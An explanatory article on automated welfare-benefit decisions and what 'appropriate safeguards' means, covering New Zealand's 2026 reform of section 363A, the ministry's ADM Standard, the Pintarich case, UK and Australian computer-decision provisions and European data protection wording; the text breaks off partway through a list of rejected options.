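# Automated decisions on welfare benefits and the meaning of "appropriate safeguards"

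## What an automated benefit decision is and why it needs a law

An automated decision on a welfare benefit is one that a computer makes and carries out without substantial involvement from an official. It may grant a payment, change its rate, suspend it, cancel it or create a debt. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, which runs the country's benefit system, gives much the same definition in *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard*: a decision "where there is no substantial human involvement in making the decision". The ministry sets its own requirements for these decisions in the ADM Standard.

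Agencies automate benefit decisions mainly because they have so many to make. In June 2022, over 900,000 New Zealanders were receiving the Winter Energy Payment, a supplement for heating. The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025), which advises ministers on a change in the law, estimates that granting those payments by hand would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks.

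Legislatures have permitted automated decision-making (ADM) on welfare benefits, often on a condition. One aim of New Zealand's 2026 reform, as listed on the official New Zealand Legislation website, is to "enable the use of ADM with appropriate safeguards". People disagree about what phrases like this require an agency to do. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the computers do and why an agency needs a legislature's permission to use them this way.

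### From application to debt

In New Zealand, a person who has injured their back can claim Jobseeker Support, the main unemployment benefit, on health grounds. Software can compare the claimant's answers with the conditions of the benefit and grant the payment if they match. *Modernising our processes* (2026), a page from Work and Income, the ministry's service for claimants, describes a narrower use, the automatic re-granting of Jobseeker Support to people who still meet all the criteria. RNZ (2025), the public broadcaster, reported the ministry's assurance that a staff member would make any decision to decline.

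Before the medical certificate supporting the payment expires, the system sends the claimant a request for a new one. If the new certificate describes the same condition in the same terms, the system records a new expiry date and the payment continues. If no certificate arrives, the system stops the payment after a set period. In either case, no official has to open the file. In the year to July 2024, the ministry processed over 400,000 certificates for this one group of claimants.

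Other payments, such as the childcare subsidy, have a general review about once a year. For these too, the system had for some time been opening reviews, asking for information, and suspending and then cancelling the payments of people who did not complete the process. Under the design in the impact statement, claimants would have at least 20 working days' warning. If they confirmed that the ministry's information about them was still correct, the system would also process the review. The ministry would judge whether someone needed more time or had a good enough reason to skip that year's review.

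Automation can do the most harm when benefits are suspended or cancelled, and a promise that only staff will decline a claim does not cover these stages. The system stops these payments because the claimant has not replied, not because it has found them ineligible. A person may fail to reply because they have moved house or are in hospital.

Somebody has to decide in advance whether an automated system will continue or change a person's payments when they do not reply. When a dependent child turned 18, the ministry used to ask the caregiver whether the child was still in education and not financially independent. If the caregiver did not answer, the system kept the child on the caregiver's benefit until 31 December. Under the 2026 changes, the question and the technology will stay the same, but Work and Income explains that the system will remove the child from the caregiver's payments if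 the caregiver does not answer.

The last step is recovering debt. An agency that has paid someone too much may ask for the money back, and a computer can detect the overpayment, calculate it and send the demand. Australia's Robodebt scheme did this by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights. Lloyd and Musgrove report in *Automated decision-making and administrative law* (2021) that a court order of November 2019 recorded that one such demand was not valid.

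### Rules, models and recommendations

Rule-based systems did everything described above. This is software that applies conditions people wrote in advance, such as stopping a payment if a certificate has not arrived by a certain day. A statistical model instead learns patterns from data about past cases and applies them to new ones, for instance to score how likely a claim is to contain an error. The people who built the model may struggle to explain a particular score.

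The ADM Standard covers both "known business rules" and patterns that come from machine learning. People confuse the two in public debate. RNZ's report was about "AI algorithms" that would renew benefits, whereas Work and Income describes decisions by "clear, set criteria" and stresses that none of this is generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. Services Australia, which pays benefits in Australia, also says in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* that it does not use AI to process claims. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, recommends that agencies specify which types of automated decision making they use, "from simple calculators to machine learning".

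Mistakes are easier to find in rules than in statistical models, because an auditor can read a rule and compare it with the statute, which is seldom possible with a model. But an assurance that a system contains no AI does not rule out widespread errors, because a wrong rule is wrong in every case to which it applies. Robodebt's error, for example, was one of simple division. Lloyd and Musgrove list the widespread replication of errors among the risks of automation in general.

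An automated decision also differs from a recommendation that an official adopts. When software drafts the outcome or flags a file but leaves an official to decide, the official is legally the decision-maker. In practice, much depends on what the official does before deciding, and the ADM Standard has no definition of "substantial" human involvement that would distinguish an official who reads the file carefully from one who approves whatever appears on the screen.

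### Why ordinary law makes automation doubtful

Benefit statutes give powers to people, usually the Secretary of State in Britain and the Secretary of the department in Australia, who act through officers they authorise. A computer is not an officer, so if the statute empowers the Secretary to cancel a payment and a program cancels it, a claimant can reasonably ask who exercised the power. *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*, an article in the English bar's magazine *Counsel*, raises the possibility that automation without human oversight amounts to an unlawful delegation of authority.

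Many of these powers also involve discretion, which is a power to choose between lawful outcomes by judging the individual case. Administrative law forbids an official to "fetter" a discretion by applying a fixed policy without considering whether the case calls for something else. A rule-based program applies its rules in exactly this way. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against Australian federal agencies, warned in a *Use of automated decision making by government consultation paper submission* that automating discretionary decisions could "very easily escalate into the improper and invalid exercise of power".

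Officials also have a duty to take relevant facts into account, but a program can use only the facts for which it has a field. Suppose an official may cancel a payment when a claimant fails to reply, and the claimant failed to reply because of a stroke. The stroke is plainly relevant, but the program can't take it into account because it isn't in the data.

These problems have arisen in practice. The New Zealand ministry's automatic reviews, suspensions and cancellations relied on sections 304 to 306 of the Social Security Act 2018, which give discretionary powers, and officials concluded that the law needed to change. A law can authorise a computer to make such decisions, or it can remove the discretion by changing "may review" to "must review at least once every 52 weeks". New Zealand's 2026 reform did both. The reform in part wrote into law what the software was already doing. The *Addendum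 to Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* says that most of the ministry's extra proposals on reviews "largely codify operational practice".

### Whether a computer's letter is a decision at all

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia had to rule on whether a computer-generated letter was legally a decision.

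Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, spoke to both men and then keyed some details into a "template bulk issue letter". The system produced the letter and sent it on 8 December 2014, and Celantano did not read it first. The office agreed in the letter to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter to lend him the money, and he paid on time. The office later told him there had been a mistake, and in 2016 it waived only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had no power to make this second decision, because the letter had already waived nearly all of the interest.

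All three judges agreed with his reading of the letter, that paying the stated sum by the stated date would clear the whole debt, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and some outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had decided to allow time for payment but had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he lacked authority to waive so large a sum. The majority took their test from *Semunigus*, an earlier case about when a refugee tribunal's decision becomes final, and conceded that the test might not suit every issue. They also accepted that the outcome could look unfair and could make official letters less reliable, but they thought such a mix-up unlikely to happen very often.

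Justice Kerr replied in dissent that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static", and that nobody in *Semunigus* had needed to consider a decision made without thought. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. In Kerr's view, if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed a garbled version unread, the office could not have disowned it, and it made no difference that a template had caused the garbling.

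Kerr also doubted that the problem would be rare, given how heavily agencies already relied on automated systems, and he seems to have been right. The majority's test is awkward for any agency that automates its decisions. Celantano had at least thought about part of the matter. When a program handles the whole matter, nobody reaches a conclusion about the claimant, so on a literal reading of the test there is no decision. The agency would then have nothing to enforce, and the claimant would have no grant to rely on and perhaps nothing to appeal against. The court did not go that far and did not need to, because an officer had typed in the details and the case did not depend on any statute giving legal force to a computer's output.

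### The early provisions on computers

Britain and Australia already had such statutes in their social security law. Section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998* allows an officer, or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", to make the Secretary of State's decisions. A contractor's computer may also make decisions that the contractor could have made itself. The wording is the same as in the text Parliament enacted, *Part I Decisions and Appeals* (1998), but it now applies to more laws, including the part of the Welfare Reform Act 2012 that created Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit.

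Section 6A of Australia's *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* authorises the Secretary to arrange for the use of computer programs, "under the Secretary's control", "for any purposes for which the Secretary or any other officer may make decisions". A decision made by a program under such an arrangement "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". Lawyers call this a deeming provision. The law treats the computer's output as the decision of a named official, whether or not that official thought about it, so the difficulty in *Pintarich* does not arise. The version that Lloyd and Musgrove reproduced in 2021 covered only the Secretary's own decisions, so the words "or any other officer" are a recent addition.

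Neither section makes an exception for decisions that call for judgement or take money away. Neither requires the agency to test the program, publish a list of what it automates, tell claimants that a computer decided, or have anyone check the result. The nearest things to a safeguard are the British officer responsible for the computer's "operation" and the Australian Secretary who has "control" of the program, but neither Act explains what that official must do.

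A deeming provision also cannot make an unlawful decision lawful. Decisions made by a program in the Secretary's name must comply with the rest of the Act, as the Secretary's own decisions must. In 2022 Australia changed its law to give officials more discretion over whether to cut off job seekers who had missed compulsory activities, but the agencies did not update their software. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, a report on a review by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the error lasted for over two years. Section 6A was in force throughout that period. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the employment department has since committed to bringing in human decision-makers and removing automation "where required by law".

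### How a claimant can challenge a decision

The British and Australian provisions left claimants the ordinary means of contesting a benefit decision, whether an official or a program made it. Section 8 of the Australian Act requires the Secretary to take into account the importance of the review system and claimants' need for information about it.

The first remedy a claimant encounters is **notice**, which means the agency tells them that it will make or has made a decision, and gives the outcome, the reasons and the way to challenge it. The other remedies are of little use without notice, because people cannot dispute a decision they do not know about. Under the ADM Standard, the ministry must also name who is accountable for an automated decision and give general information about how automation produced it.

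The next step is **internal reconsideration**, in which an official of the same agency looks at the decision again. This counts as human review because it takes place after the decision. The ADM Standard allows only people to do it, and they must have the power to correct the decision and to review more than the part the computer handled.

If the agency stands by its decision, the claimant can bring an **appeal** before a separate body, in most countries a tribunal. An appeal is a challenge on the merits, which means the tribunal considers what the right decision would have been and can replace the agency's decision with it.

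**Judicial review** usually comes last, and it is narrower. A court examines whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one or even a fair one. Pintarich's case was a judicial review. The majority acknowledged that people might think it unfair for the tax office to go back on its letter, but dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay the office's costs.

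## What the words "appropriate safeguards" leave undecided

A government that promises "appropriate safeguards" for automated decisions presumably means more than these ordinary remedies, but the phrase gives little idea of what else it covers. European law has used similar phrases since 1995 without defining any of them.

### Where the phrase comes from

*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal 2020) traces the European rule to a French government draft of 1976, which would have banned fully automated decisions in courts and public administration. The draft followed a scandal over SAFARI, a plan to link all the data the state held on each citizen through a single identifier. Legislators extended the ban to private bodies before the law passed in 1978. They feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", although the systems they had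 in mind hardly existed yet.

In 1990 the European Commission proposed a similar ban, also without exceptions. The European Parliament accepted that some automated decisions might be necessary, so it added exceptions, on the condition that there were safeguards for the people affected. The two European laws that followed, the Data Protection Directive of 1995 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, kept that condition. Better Regulation, a legal information service, reproduces the Directive's wording. In both laws, the "data subject" is the person whom the data describe.

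| Text | Words used | Whose interests | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 Directive, Article 15(2)(a), on contracts | "suitable measures to safeguard his legitimate interests" | The data subject's | Binding |
| 1995 Directive, Article 15(2)(b), on decisions a law permits | "measures to safeguard the data subject's legitimate interests" | The data subject's | Binding |
| GDPR, Article 22(2)(b), on decisions a law permits | "suitable measures to safeguard the data subject's rights and freedoms and legitimate interests" | The data subject's | Binding |
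| New Zealand's official statement of its 2026 bill | "with appropriate safeguards" | Not stated | Explanatory |

Welfare agencies usually base automated decisions on a law, not on a contract with the claimant. For decisions based on a law, the Directive required only "measures", and the GDPR added the word "suitable". The GDPR also lists minimum measures, starting with the right to human intervention, but only for decisions based on a contract or consent. A legislature that automates benefits therefore has to decide for itself which measures are suitable. The European Union did use the exact words "appropriate safeguards" in its 2016 directive on police data, which requires at least human intervention on request.

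The European texts do specify that the measures must protect the data subject and that the law permitting the automated decision must contain them. The New Zealand phrase makes neither point clear.

### The words are not in New Zealand's Act

1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions*, a report on the bill's final reading in May 2026, reported that the law allows the ministry to approve automated systems for any decision "with appropriate safeguards". The quotation is accurate, but it comes from the explanatory note at the front of New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, where the minister describes the bill's purpose. The note comes before the line "The Parliament of New Zealand enacts as follows", and Parliament enacts only the text after that line.

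The phrase "appropriate safeguards" appears twice in the note's general statement of policy, once as an objective and once in a description of the new power. The clause-by-clause analysis describes the power in almost identical terms but doesn't mention safeguards. The New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026* then made five changes to section 363A, the authorising provision, but none of them inserted the phrase. The phrase is also absent from the consolidated text of the *Social Security Act 2018*. Section 363A(1) of that text permits the ministry to approve a system "to make any decision" under the legislation it administers, and contains nothing further. The Act's purpose section doesn't mention automation.

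Section 363A(4) still limits the power. The ministry may approve a system "only if" four conditions hold, concerning control of the system, its reliability, the ADM Standard and the availability of staff. These conditions are operative, meaning they bind the ministry. If "with appropriate safeguards" had been one of them, a claimant whose payments stopped could have argued in court that the safeguards were inadequate, so the ministry had no power to use the system. As the law stands, the claimant has to show a breach of one of the four conditions or of another rule of law.

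A statement of purpose can only guide interpretation. New Zealand courts read a statute in light of its purpose, so the promise of safeguards might matter where the Act is unclear. For example, the condition that a person is "always available, as an alternative" to the system, one of four in the Act, could mean that a claimant may ask for a person to decide, or only that the ministry employs people who could. A judge who consulted the explanatory note would have a reason to prefer the more protective meaning, but could not use the note to add a fifth condition. Under section 13, even the guides Parliament put in the Act are "by way of explanation only".

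There is little else to consult for the meaning of "appropriate". Parliament debated the bill under urgency, so it avoided select committee scrutiny and public consultation (Crimp, *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*). *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (CCS Disability Action, 2026) relays a warning from the Human Rights Commission that this removed a critical step for testing whether the safeguards protect people's rights. A committee might also have recorded what its members took "appropriate" to mean.

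The debate does little to clarify the phrase, because MPs had different things in mind. 1News reports that the government pointed to human oversight and protections against bias, while Labour's Helen White wanted to safeguard claimants' contact with other people. Parmjeet Parmar of ACT, which is in the governing coalition, thought the safeguards adequate. Oriini Kaipara of Te Pāti Māori had heard such assurances before, and recalled unlawful debt recovery by the ministry.

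### What the phrase leaves open

New Zealand's orphan's benefit goes to people raising a child whose parents have died, for example. Under the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), dated 1 July, the ministry's system continues this benefit if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the carer does not respond in time. Suppose a carer is in hospital, misses the deadline and loses the payment. Whether the safeguards were appropriate depends on the answers to several questions.

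One open question is which risk the safeguards must be appropriate to. Wrongly continuing the benefit loses the state money and may leave the carer in debt, while wrongly suspending it leaves the household without money it was counting on. Checking the carer's online answers reduces only the risk of overpayment, because a carer who never replied has given no answers to check.

The risk also varies by payment. After a suspension, the Ministry of Social Development must cancel most benefits if eight weeks pass without the required reply, and the cancellation takes effect from the date of suspension. For some recipients of New Zealand Superannuation, the state pension, the period is two years. The four conditions for approving a system do not vary by payment. According to the ministry's impact statement, they applied only to some child support payments when they came into force in 2023. They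 now apply to automated decisions across the benefit system, and Parliament has not changed them. The ministry can adjust for risk through the ADM Standard, which requires monitoring "proportionate to the risks involved", but the Standard does not rank risks.

Officials can also give seemingly inconsistent answers about how large the risk is. The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) is a disclosure statement, a form that helps Parliament to scrutinise a bill. The ministry answered yes when asked whether any group might suffer "a substantial unavoidable loss of income or wealth", but no when asked whether the bill created or amended a decision-making power that could significantly affect people's rights or interests. The two answers are compatible if automation only changes how the ministry uses powers it already has, but people who take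 that view will tend to think modest safeguards are enough.

The wording also leaves unclear whether the safeguards are meant to protect the claimant or the agency. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Automated Decision-Making Legislative Enabling Framework* (2025), a briefing on the proposed power, the ministry was already using automated decision-making in 33 processes and considered it essential to continue. The ministry withheld the legal advice when it released the briefing, so outsiders cannot tell to what extent fear of a legal challenge motivated the request.

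If someone on Jobseeker Support cannot get a doctor's appointment before their medical certificate expires, a clear statutory power to suspend the payment protects the ministry from a lawsuit but does nothing for the claimant, who needs a phone call or a few more weeks. Some measures protect both, such as checking the program's rules against the statute. Where their interests differ, the European wording favours the claimant, while the New Zealand wording favours neither.

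The words "appropriate safeguards" also leave open when a safeguard must operate. It can operate before the agency switches the system on, as reliability tests do, before the system acts on a particular person, or after it has acted, as appeals do. At the middle stage, the ministry may extend the deadline for a review by up to 20 working days, but only if the person makes contact before the deadline and has a good reason for needing more time. The carer in hospital may be too ill to make contact in time, and would then have to challenge the suspension after the money had stopped.

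The phrase "appropriate safeguards" may add little if it only means a right of appeal. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, expected Article 15 of the 1995 Directive to matter less for public bodies than for companies, at least in countries where people already had broad rights of appeal against official decisions. Benefit claimants in New Zealand have such rights, and section 363D preserves them for automated decisions without adding to them. To give claimants anything new, the safeguards would probably have to apply before the payment stops.

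The ministry also judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Under section 363A, it must be "satisfied" about the system's reliability and its consistency with the ADM Standard, which the ministry itself approves after consulting the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission. Suppose tests showed that automated reviews wrongly suspended the disability allowance more often for people with intellectual disabilities than for others, and that the ministry had narrowed the gap but could not close it. The version of the Standard in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (7 May 2026) lets the Business Owner, the official accountable for the process, accept the remaining risk. If the bias cannot be "sufficiently" mitigated, staff must take a substantial part in the decisions, but the Standard has no measure of what is sufficient.

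Bodies outside the ministry may well judge the safeguards differently. The Ministry of Social Development records that the Office of the Privacy Commissioner supported the stronger safeguards but "remains concerned" about the general power. The Legislation Design and Advisory Committee, which advises departments on drafting laws, also raised the risks of such a broad provision. The ministry strengthened the oversight in response, but kept its "flexibility for future use" and concluded that the safeguards were robust.

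Finally, the phrase "with appropriate safeguards" does not settle whether a missing safeguard invalidates the decision. Suppose the ministry automates suspensions of the childcare subsidy and forgets to publish the fact. The New Zealand Parliament made publication compulsory in section 363B, but provided that a failure to publish on time does not by itself make the use of the system invalid. A parent could not recover the subsidy on that ground alone. Publication is a duty on the agency, whereas the words "only if" in section 363A(4) look more like a condition of the system's lawful use. "With appropriate safeguards" could impose either a duty or a condition.

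The difference matters because agencies do make mistakes with formalities. The ministry's notice about the orphan's benefit cited section 363A(3) as its legal authority, but the repeal of that subsection took effect on the date of the notice. A carer would be unlikely to get a suspension overturned because of a wrong reference. The carer would have a much better argument if the ministry had never tested the system, but many possible failures are less serious than that and more serious than a wrong reference.

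### For and against open wording

The best reason to leave the phrase open is that legislators cannot foresee the technology or all of its uses. A list of required tests in Britain's *Social Security Act 1998* would probably not have mentioned statistical models. A fixed list also requires the same tests for different kinds of decisions. It would be sensible to telephone a carer before suspending an orphan's benefit, but a waste of money to telephone everyone who is due the Winter Energy Payment before granting it.

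An open duty can also require more than a list, because an agency can tick off every item on a list and still run a harmful system. Djeffal argues that Article 22 of the GDPR requires those responsible for a system to design it around the rights and interests of the people it affects, not just follow a strict set of rules. On this reading, they must assess all the system's good and bad effects and reduce the bad ones.

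The best argument against open wording is that nobody can tell in advance whether an agency has complied. Bygrave found "a considerable amount of ambiguity" in the conditions for using the right in Article 15, and very little help in the Directive's preamble or drafting papers. "Suitable measures" is no more precise. Until a court rules, the agency in practice decides for itself whether it has complied, and a ruling requires a claimant who has lost a payment and is able to sue. The uncertainty also harms a conscientious agency, which may spend years building a system that a judge then finds inadequate.

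Changing technology is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but it does not justify omitting whose interests the safeguards protect, who judges them, or what happens if they are missing. A legislature can settle those points without knowing anything about the software. The European texts settle the first in a few words.

There are four main views of what "appropriate safeguards" should be. In New Zealand's view, the agency should write a standard for its own systems and follow it. European and British data protection law treats safeguards mainly as rights that the affected person can use. Others would limit what a computer may decide, so that it could grant a payment, for instance, but not stop one. A fourth view is that protection has to come from testing and overseeing the system as a whole, because individual complaints will not reveal all its faults.

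## The view that the agency should set the safeguards: New Zealand's Act of 2026

New Zealand's Parliament requires the Ministry of Social Development to write its own standard for automated decisions. The ministry reasons that it can amend its own rules much faster than Parliament can amend a statute, which matters when the technology keeps changing. The Act adds a few conditions that apply whatever the ministry writes. How much claimants gain depends on how demanding those conditions are and how strict the ministry's standard is.

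### From child support to any decision

The power started with a single task, counting child support as income. In July 2023 the state began to pass on child support to parents on a benefit, and the Ministry of Social Development had to include it when working out their payments. The ministry expected this to affect about 50,800 families a year. Its *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) estimates that doing the work by hand would have required about 150 extra staff. Parliament added sections 363A to 363D to the Social Security Act 2018 so that a computer could do it instead, and most of today's statutory safeguards date from then.

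The ministry's notice in the New Zealand Gazette of June 2023 covered matching child support to claimants and charging it as income. It also covered repeat applications for Temporary Additional Support from people whose circumstances had not changed. A revised agreement with the tax department, which supplies the child support data, allowed the ministry to charge the income without giving ten working days' notice. The first use of section 363A therefore omitted a protection that people might have expected automation to require.

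Two laws of 2025 extended the use of automation. The New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security Amendment Act 2025* amended section 363A from 1 July that year, when new rules on the expiry and re-granting of Jobseeker Support took effect. People had to reapply every 26 weeks, and the ministry wanted software to handle part of the process. The other law, outlined in the Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill* (2025), introduced partly automated reviews of certain benefits at least once every 52 weeks.

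Until 2026 the ministry could automate only the matters listed in section 363A(3). The 2026 Act replaced that list with a definition that covers every provision of the legislation the ministry administers, including the laws on New Zealand Superannuation and part of the law on veterans' pensions. The definition also covers "administrative programmes", which are schemes of assistance with no basis in legislation. An auditor therefore cannot check a computer program for one of these schemes against legislation, as they could for Jobseeker Support.

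The government introduced the bill under urgency on Thursday 28 May 2026, and 1News reported its third reading the next day. CCS Disability Action, a disability organisation, dates all the readings to 28 May, probably because a sitting under urgency keeps its starting date. The New Zealand Parliament's page for the bill gives 4 June as the date of royal assent, but the published Act gives 5 June. The general power took effect on 1 July, and the ministry announced a use of it the same day. The changes for children turning 18 took effect on 4 September, and those for medical certificates on 30 November.

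### The conditions in the Act

The 2026 Act greatly widened what the ministry may automate, but it made only two changes to the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Where it stands | What the 2026 Act did |
|---|---|---|
| The department controls the system | 363A(4)(a) | Left it unchanged |
| The system is reasonably reliable | 363A(4)(b) | Left it unchanged |
| Its use is consistent with the ADM Standard | 363A(4)(c) and (6A) | Kept the condition and added seven topics that the Standard must address |
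| A person is available as an alternative | 363A(4)(d) | Left it unchanged |
| The ministry consults others on the Standard | 363A(6)(a) | Added the Human Rights Commission and anyone else the ministry considers appropriate |
| The ministry reviews the Standard every three years | 363A(6)(b) | Left it unchanged |
| The ministry publishes the Standard and its uses of automation | 363A(6)(c) and (d), 363B | Left it unchanged |
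| Staff may substitute a more favourable decision | 363C | Left it unchanged |
| Rights of review and appeal stay the same | 363D | Left it unchanged |

The condition that the department control the system plainly excludes a system that somebody else runs. It is harder to apply to software that the ministry rents from a company and can switch off but can't inspect, because the Act does not define control.

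The system must also have the capacity to make the decision "with reasonable reliability". The ministry takes this to require testing for accuracy, which is surely right, but the Act sets no figure. If software handled the 400,000 medical certificates mentioned earlier and got one in a hundred wrong, it would make 4,000 mistakes a year. An official or many judges could call that reasonable. A system that applies a badly chosen rule could also meet the requirement. For example, a program may suspend everybody who has not replied by a certain date with perfect reliability, even if many of them are still eligible.

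A person must be "always available, as an alternative" to the system. However a court interprets those words, the ministry has promised that claimants can continue to deal with it in person, by telephone or on paper. The ministry made this promise in response to a concern raised by the National Beneficiaries Advocacy Consultative Group. It helps people who dislike computers or have no access to one, but it does little for someone who has missed the ministry's letter, since that person does not know there is anything to ask about.

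Section 363A(7) is a deeming provision, so claimants have a decision to challenge and the problem in *Pintarich* does not arise. They can generally take the outcome of a benefit review to a benefits review committee, and from there to an appeal authority and the courts. A medical board hears appeals on medical questions. Section 363D leaves these rights unchanged, except that it limits the grounds for reviewing some child support income.

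Section 363C lets an official replace an automated decision with a more favourable one without waiting for an appeal. But the official "is not obliged" to do so, and the new decision must be one that "could have been made" under the same provision. The second restriction may matter a good deal when the provision leaves no choice. Under the Act, the ministry now "must suspend" a benefit when the claimant does not answer a review in time, so an official who thinks the result harsh seems to have nothing more favourable to substitute. The section also lets officials vary the terms or conditions of an automated decision, without requiring the change to favour the claimant.

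Before the 2026 Act, the ministry had to consult only the Privacy Commissioner about the Standard. The Act sensibly adds the Human Rights Commission, although consultation gives neither body a veto. The wider duty began on 1 July, slightly too late for the current Standard, which the ministry issued on 7 May. The next compulsory review is not due until 2029, so the Commission may wait three years to be consulted unless the ministry amends the Standard sooner.

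The seven compulsory topics are accuracy and reliability, bias and discrimination, legal and policy considerations, fraud, transparency, human oversight, and compliance and assurance. The ministry's Standard, published in the New Zealand Gazette three weeks before the bill reached Parliament, uses the same topics as its headings, in the same order. Parliament in effect made the ministry's own headings compulsory, so a future chief executive cannot delete the part on human oversight but could rewrite it to require very little.

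The ministry must publish which decisions it automates and which system makes them. Its notice of 1 July 2026 in the New Zealand Gazette describes the decisions in some detail but identifies the system only as "an automated electronic system". The software will continue and suspend the orphan's benefit and the similar unsupported child's benefit. It will also look for carers whose circumstances excuse them from a review and apply the exception without their having to ask, which helps claimants provided the ministry's records are up to date.

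### What the ministry requires of itself

Most of the detail is in the ADM Standard. It applies when somebody proposes to automate a decision that could affect a person's entitlement to support or the related obligations and sanctions. The 2026 version added sanctions to this list. The duties apply to proposals and the formal compliance check applies to "all new uses", so it is not obvious how the Standard covers a process that the ministry automated years ago.

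Before a system starts, the ministry must assess whether the system will produce the expected results and whether it will deny anyone their correct entitlement. A separate assessment covers bias, which the Standard defines as a tendency to create unfair and unjustified outcomes for a group. According to the Standard, some bias comes from old data and some from social conditions that leave certain groups overrepresented. Automation must not add any burden for the people it directly affects, such as by making services harder to reach. The ministry then certifies the system for security, privacy, human rights and ethics through an in-house process.

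The Ministry of Social Development must notify each person after the decision. The notice includes general information about the automation but not the reasons in the individual case. The Standard does not entitle a mother whose childcare subsidy stops, for example, to know which fact about her produced the result. The 2023 version required the ministry to make clear to the individual that a decision "was made using automation". The new version leaves this to the general information. The ministry may also withhold part of an explanation, for reasons such as fraud prevention, if it indicates what it has left out and why.

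The rules on human review have improved since 2023, when the Standard required only that the review of a challenged decision not be automated. An official with no authority to change anything could have satisfied that requirement. Reviewers must now have the power to correct the decision and to look beyond the part that the computer handled. If a claimant's certificate went astray, for example, the reviewer can ask what happened to it instead of only confirming that the system found no certificate.

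After a system starts, the ministry must monitor it regularly, in proportion to the risk, and must have agreed beforehand how to fund and carry out the monitoring. If monitoring reveals a fault, the ministry must correct it "as soon as practicable" or bring staff into the process. The system may keep running in the meantime. The Standard does not require the ministry to switch off a faulty system, find the people it has already harmed or repay them, although other laws may require some of this.

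A fuller compliance review takes place at least every three years, and sooner for riskier systems. The Australian agencies unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments for over two years, so a review every three years could have missed this entirely. Catching such problems between reviews therefore depends largely on the regular monitoring, but the Standard sets no minimum frequency for it and does not require the results to be published.

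### Exceptions and accepted risks

The Standard allows the ministry's chief executive to approve "any exception" before a system starts. It sets no grounds or time limit for exceptions and does not require the ministry to publish them. Such a clause can be justified after an earthquake, for example, when the ministry might need to pay thousands of people within days and a full assessment of bias could wait. But the clause is not limited to emergencies or payments, so the chief executive could also waive the rules on notice for a system that stops benefits.

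The Act would still apply, and section 363A(4)(c) requires the use of a system to be consistent with the Standard. A claimant could argue that a system that skips part of the Standard fails that condition. The ministry could answer that the Standard provides for exceptions, so an approved exception is consistent with it. The ministry's argument seems stronger, and if it is correct, the chief executive can in practice relax one of the four statutory conditions.

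The Business Owner has similar latitude. Besides leftover bias, this official may accept a higher risk of fraud and the legal risk of automating a discretion. For example, section 363A covers any decision, so the ministry could lawfully approve a system to judge whether a claimant had a good and sufficient reason for needing more time. Its lawyers might warn that applying fixed rules to claimants' reasons would fetter the discretion. The Standard requires the Business Owner to have this risk identified, but then allows the official to accept it.

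Accepting a legal risk does not make the decision lawful, and the Standard separately requires automated decisions to be lawful. Every large organisation runs some legal risks, and somebody has to be responsible for them, but here the Business Owner accepts the risk without bearing most of it. If the lawyers were right, claimants would lose payments until one of them managed to bring a case, while the Business Owner would have a system that met its targets. An official from outside the project would be better placed to decide whether to take the risk.

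### The ministry's case

The ministry estimates that granting the Winter Energy Payment by hand would take 600 full-time staff eight weeks. That is roughly 38 grants per person per working day, or one every 13 minutes, a plausible rate for opening a file, checking it and recording the result. People would wait longer for help with heating, and the staff would not be available for other work. The ministry wants them to talk with people about employment, which it hopes will contribute to the government's target of 50,000 fewer people on Jobseeker Support by 2030.

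The ministry also argues that automation can be kinder, because an automatic grant spares people a face-to-face appointment. Some young Māori mothers have reported stress and stigma when they apply for support in person. Louise Upston, the minister, argued more broadly in the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* that the ministry makes millions of decisions a year, many of them straightforward, and that the law had not kept up.

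These arguments are persuasive about granting payments, but the case for automating suspensions rests more on cost. The ministry describes sending letters and suspending benefits by hand as "low-value administrative tasks", and points out that regular reviews prevent debts from building up. Its analysis does not show that automation makes these decisions more accurate. The ministry expected no change in the likelihood of correct payment for medical reviews or the annual reviews it examined, because software was already doing the work. For children turning 18, it conceded that a staff member might reach a "more considered determination" of how long the child should stay on the caregiver's benefit, but it rejected that option as slow and expensive.

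The ministry compared three general options: doing nothing, removing almost all automation, and authorising automation across everything it does. A broad power looks like common sense when compared with removing almost all automation. But none of the three options would have authorised automatic grants while leaving staff to decide on suspensions.

The ministry also considered four ways of strengthening the safeguards, and in 2025 it rejected all of them:

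- **A list in legislation of every automated process.** The ministry thought this would add little to what it already publishes, and that amending the list would become more and more burdensome as automation spread.
- **More prescriptive law, with the main principles of the Standard in the Act.** This would reduce its flexibility while the technology was changing and the ministry was still learning. It might also conflict with any later rules for the whole government.
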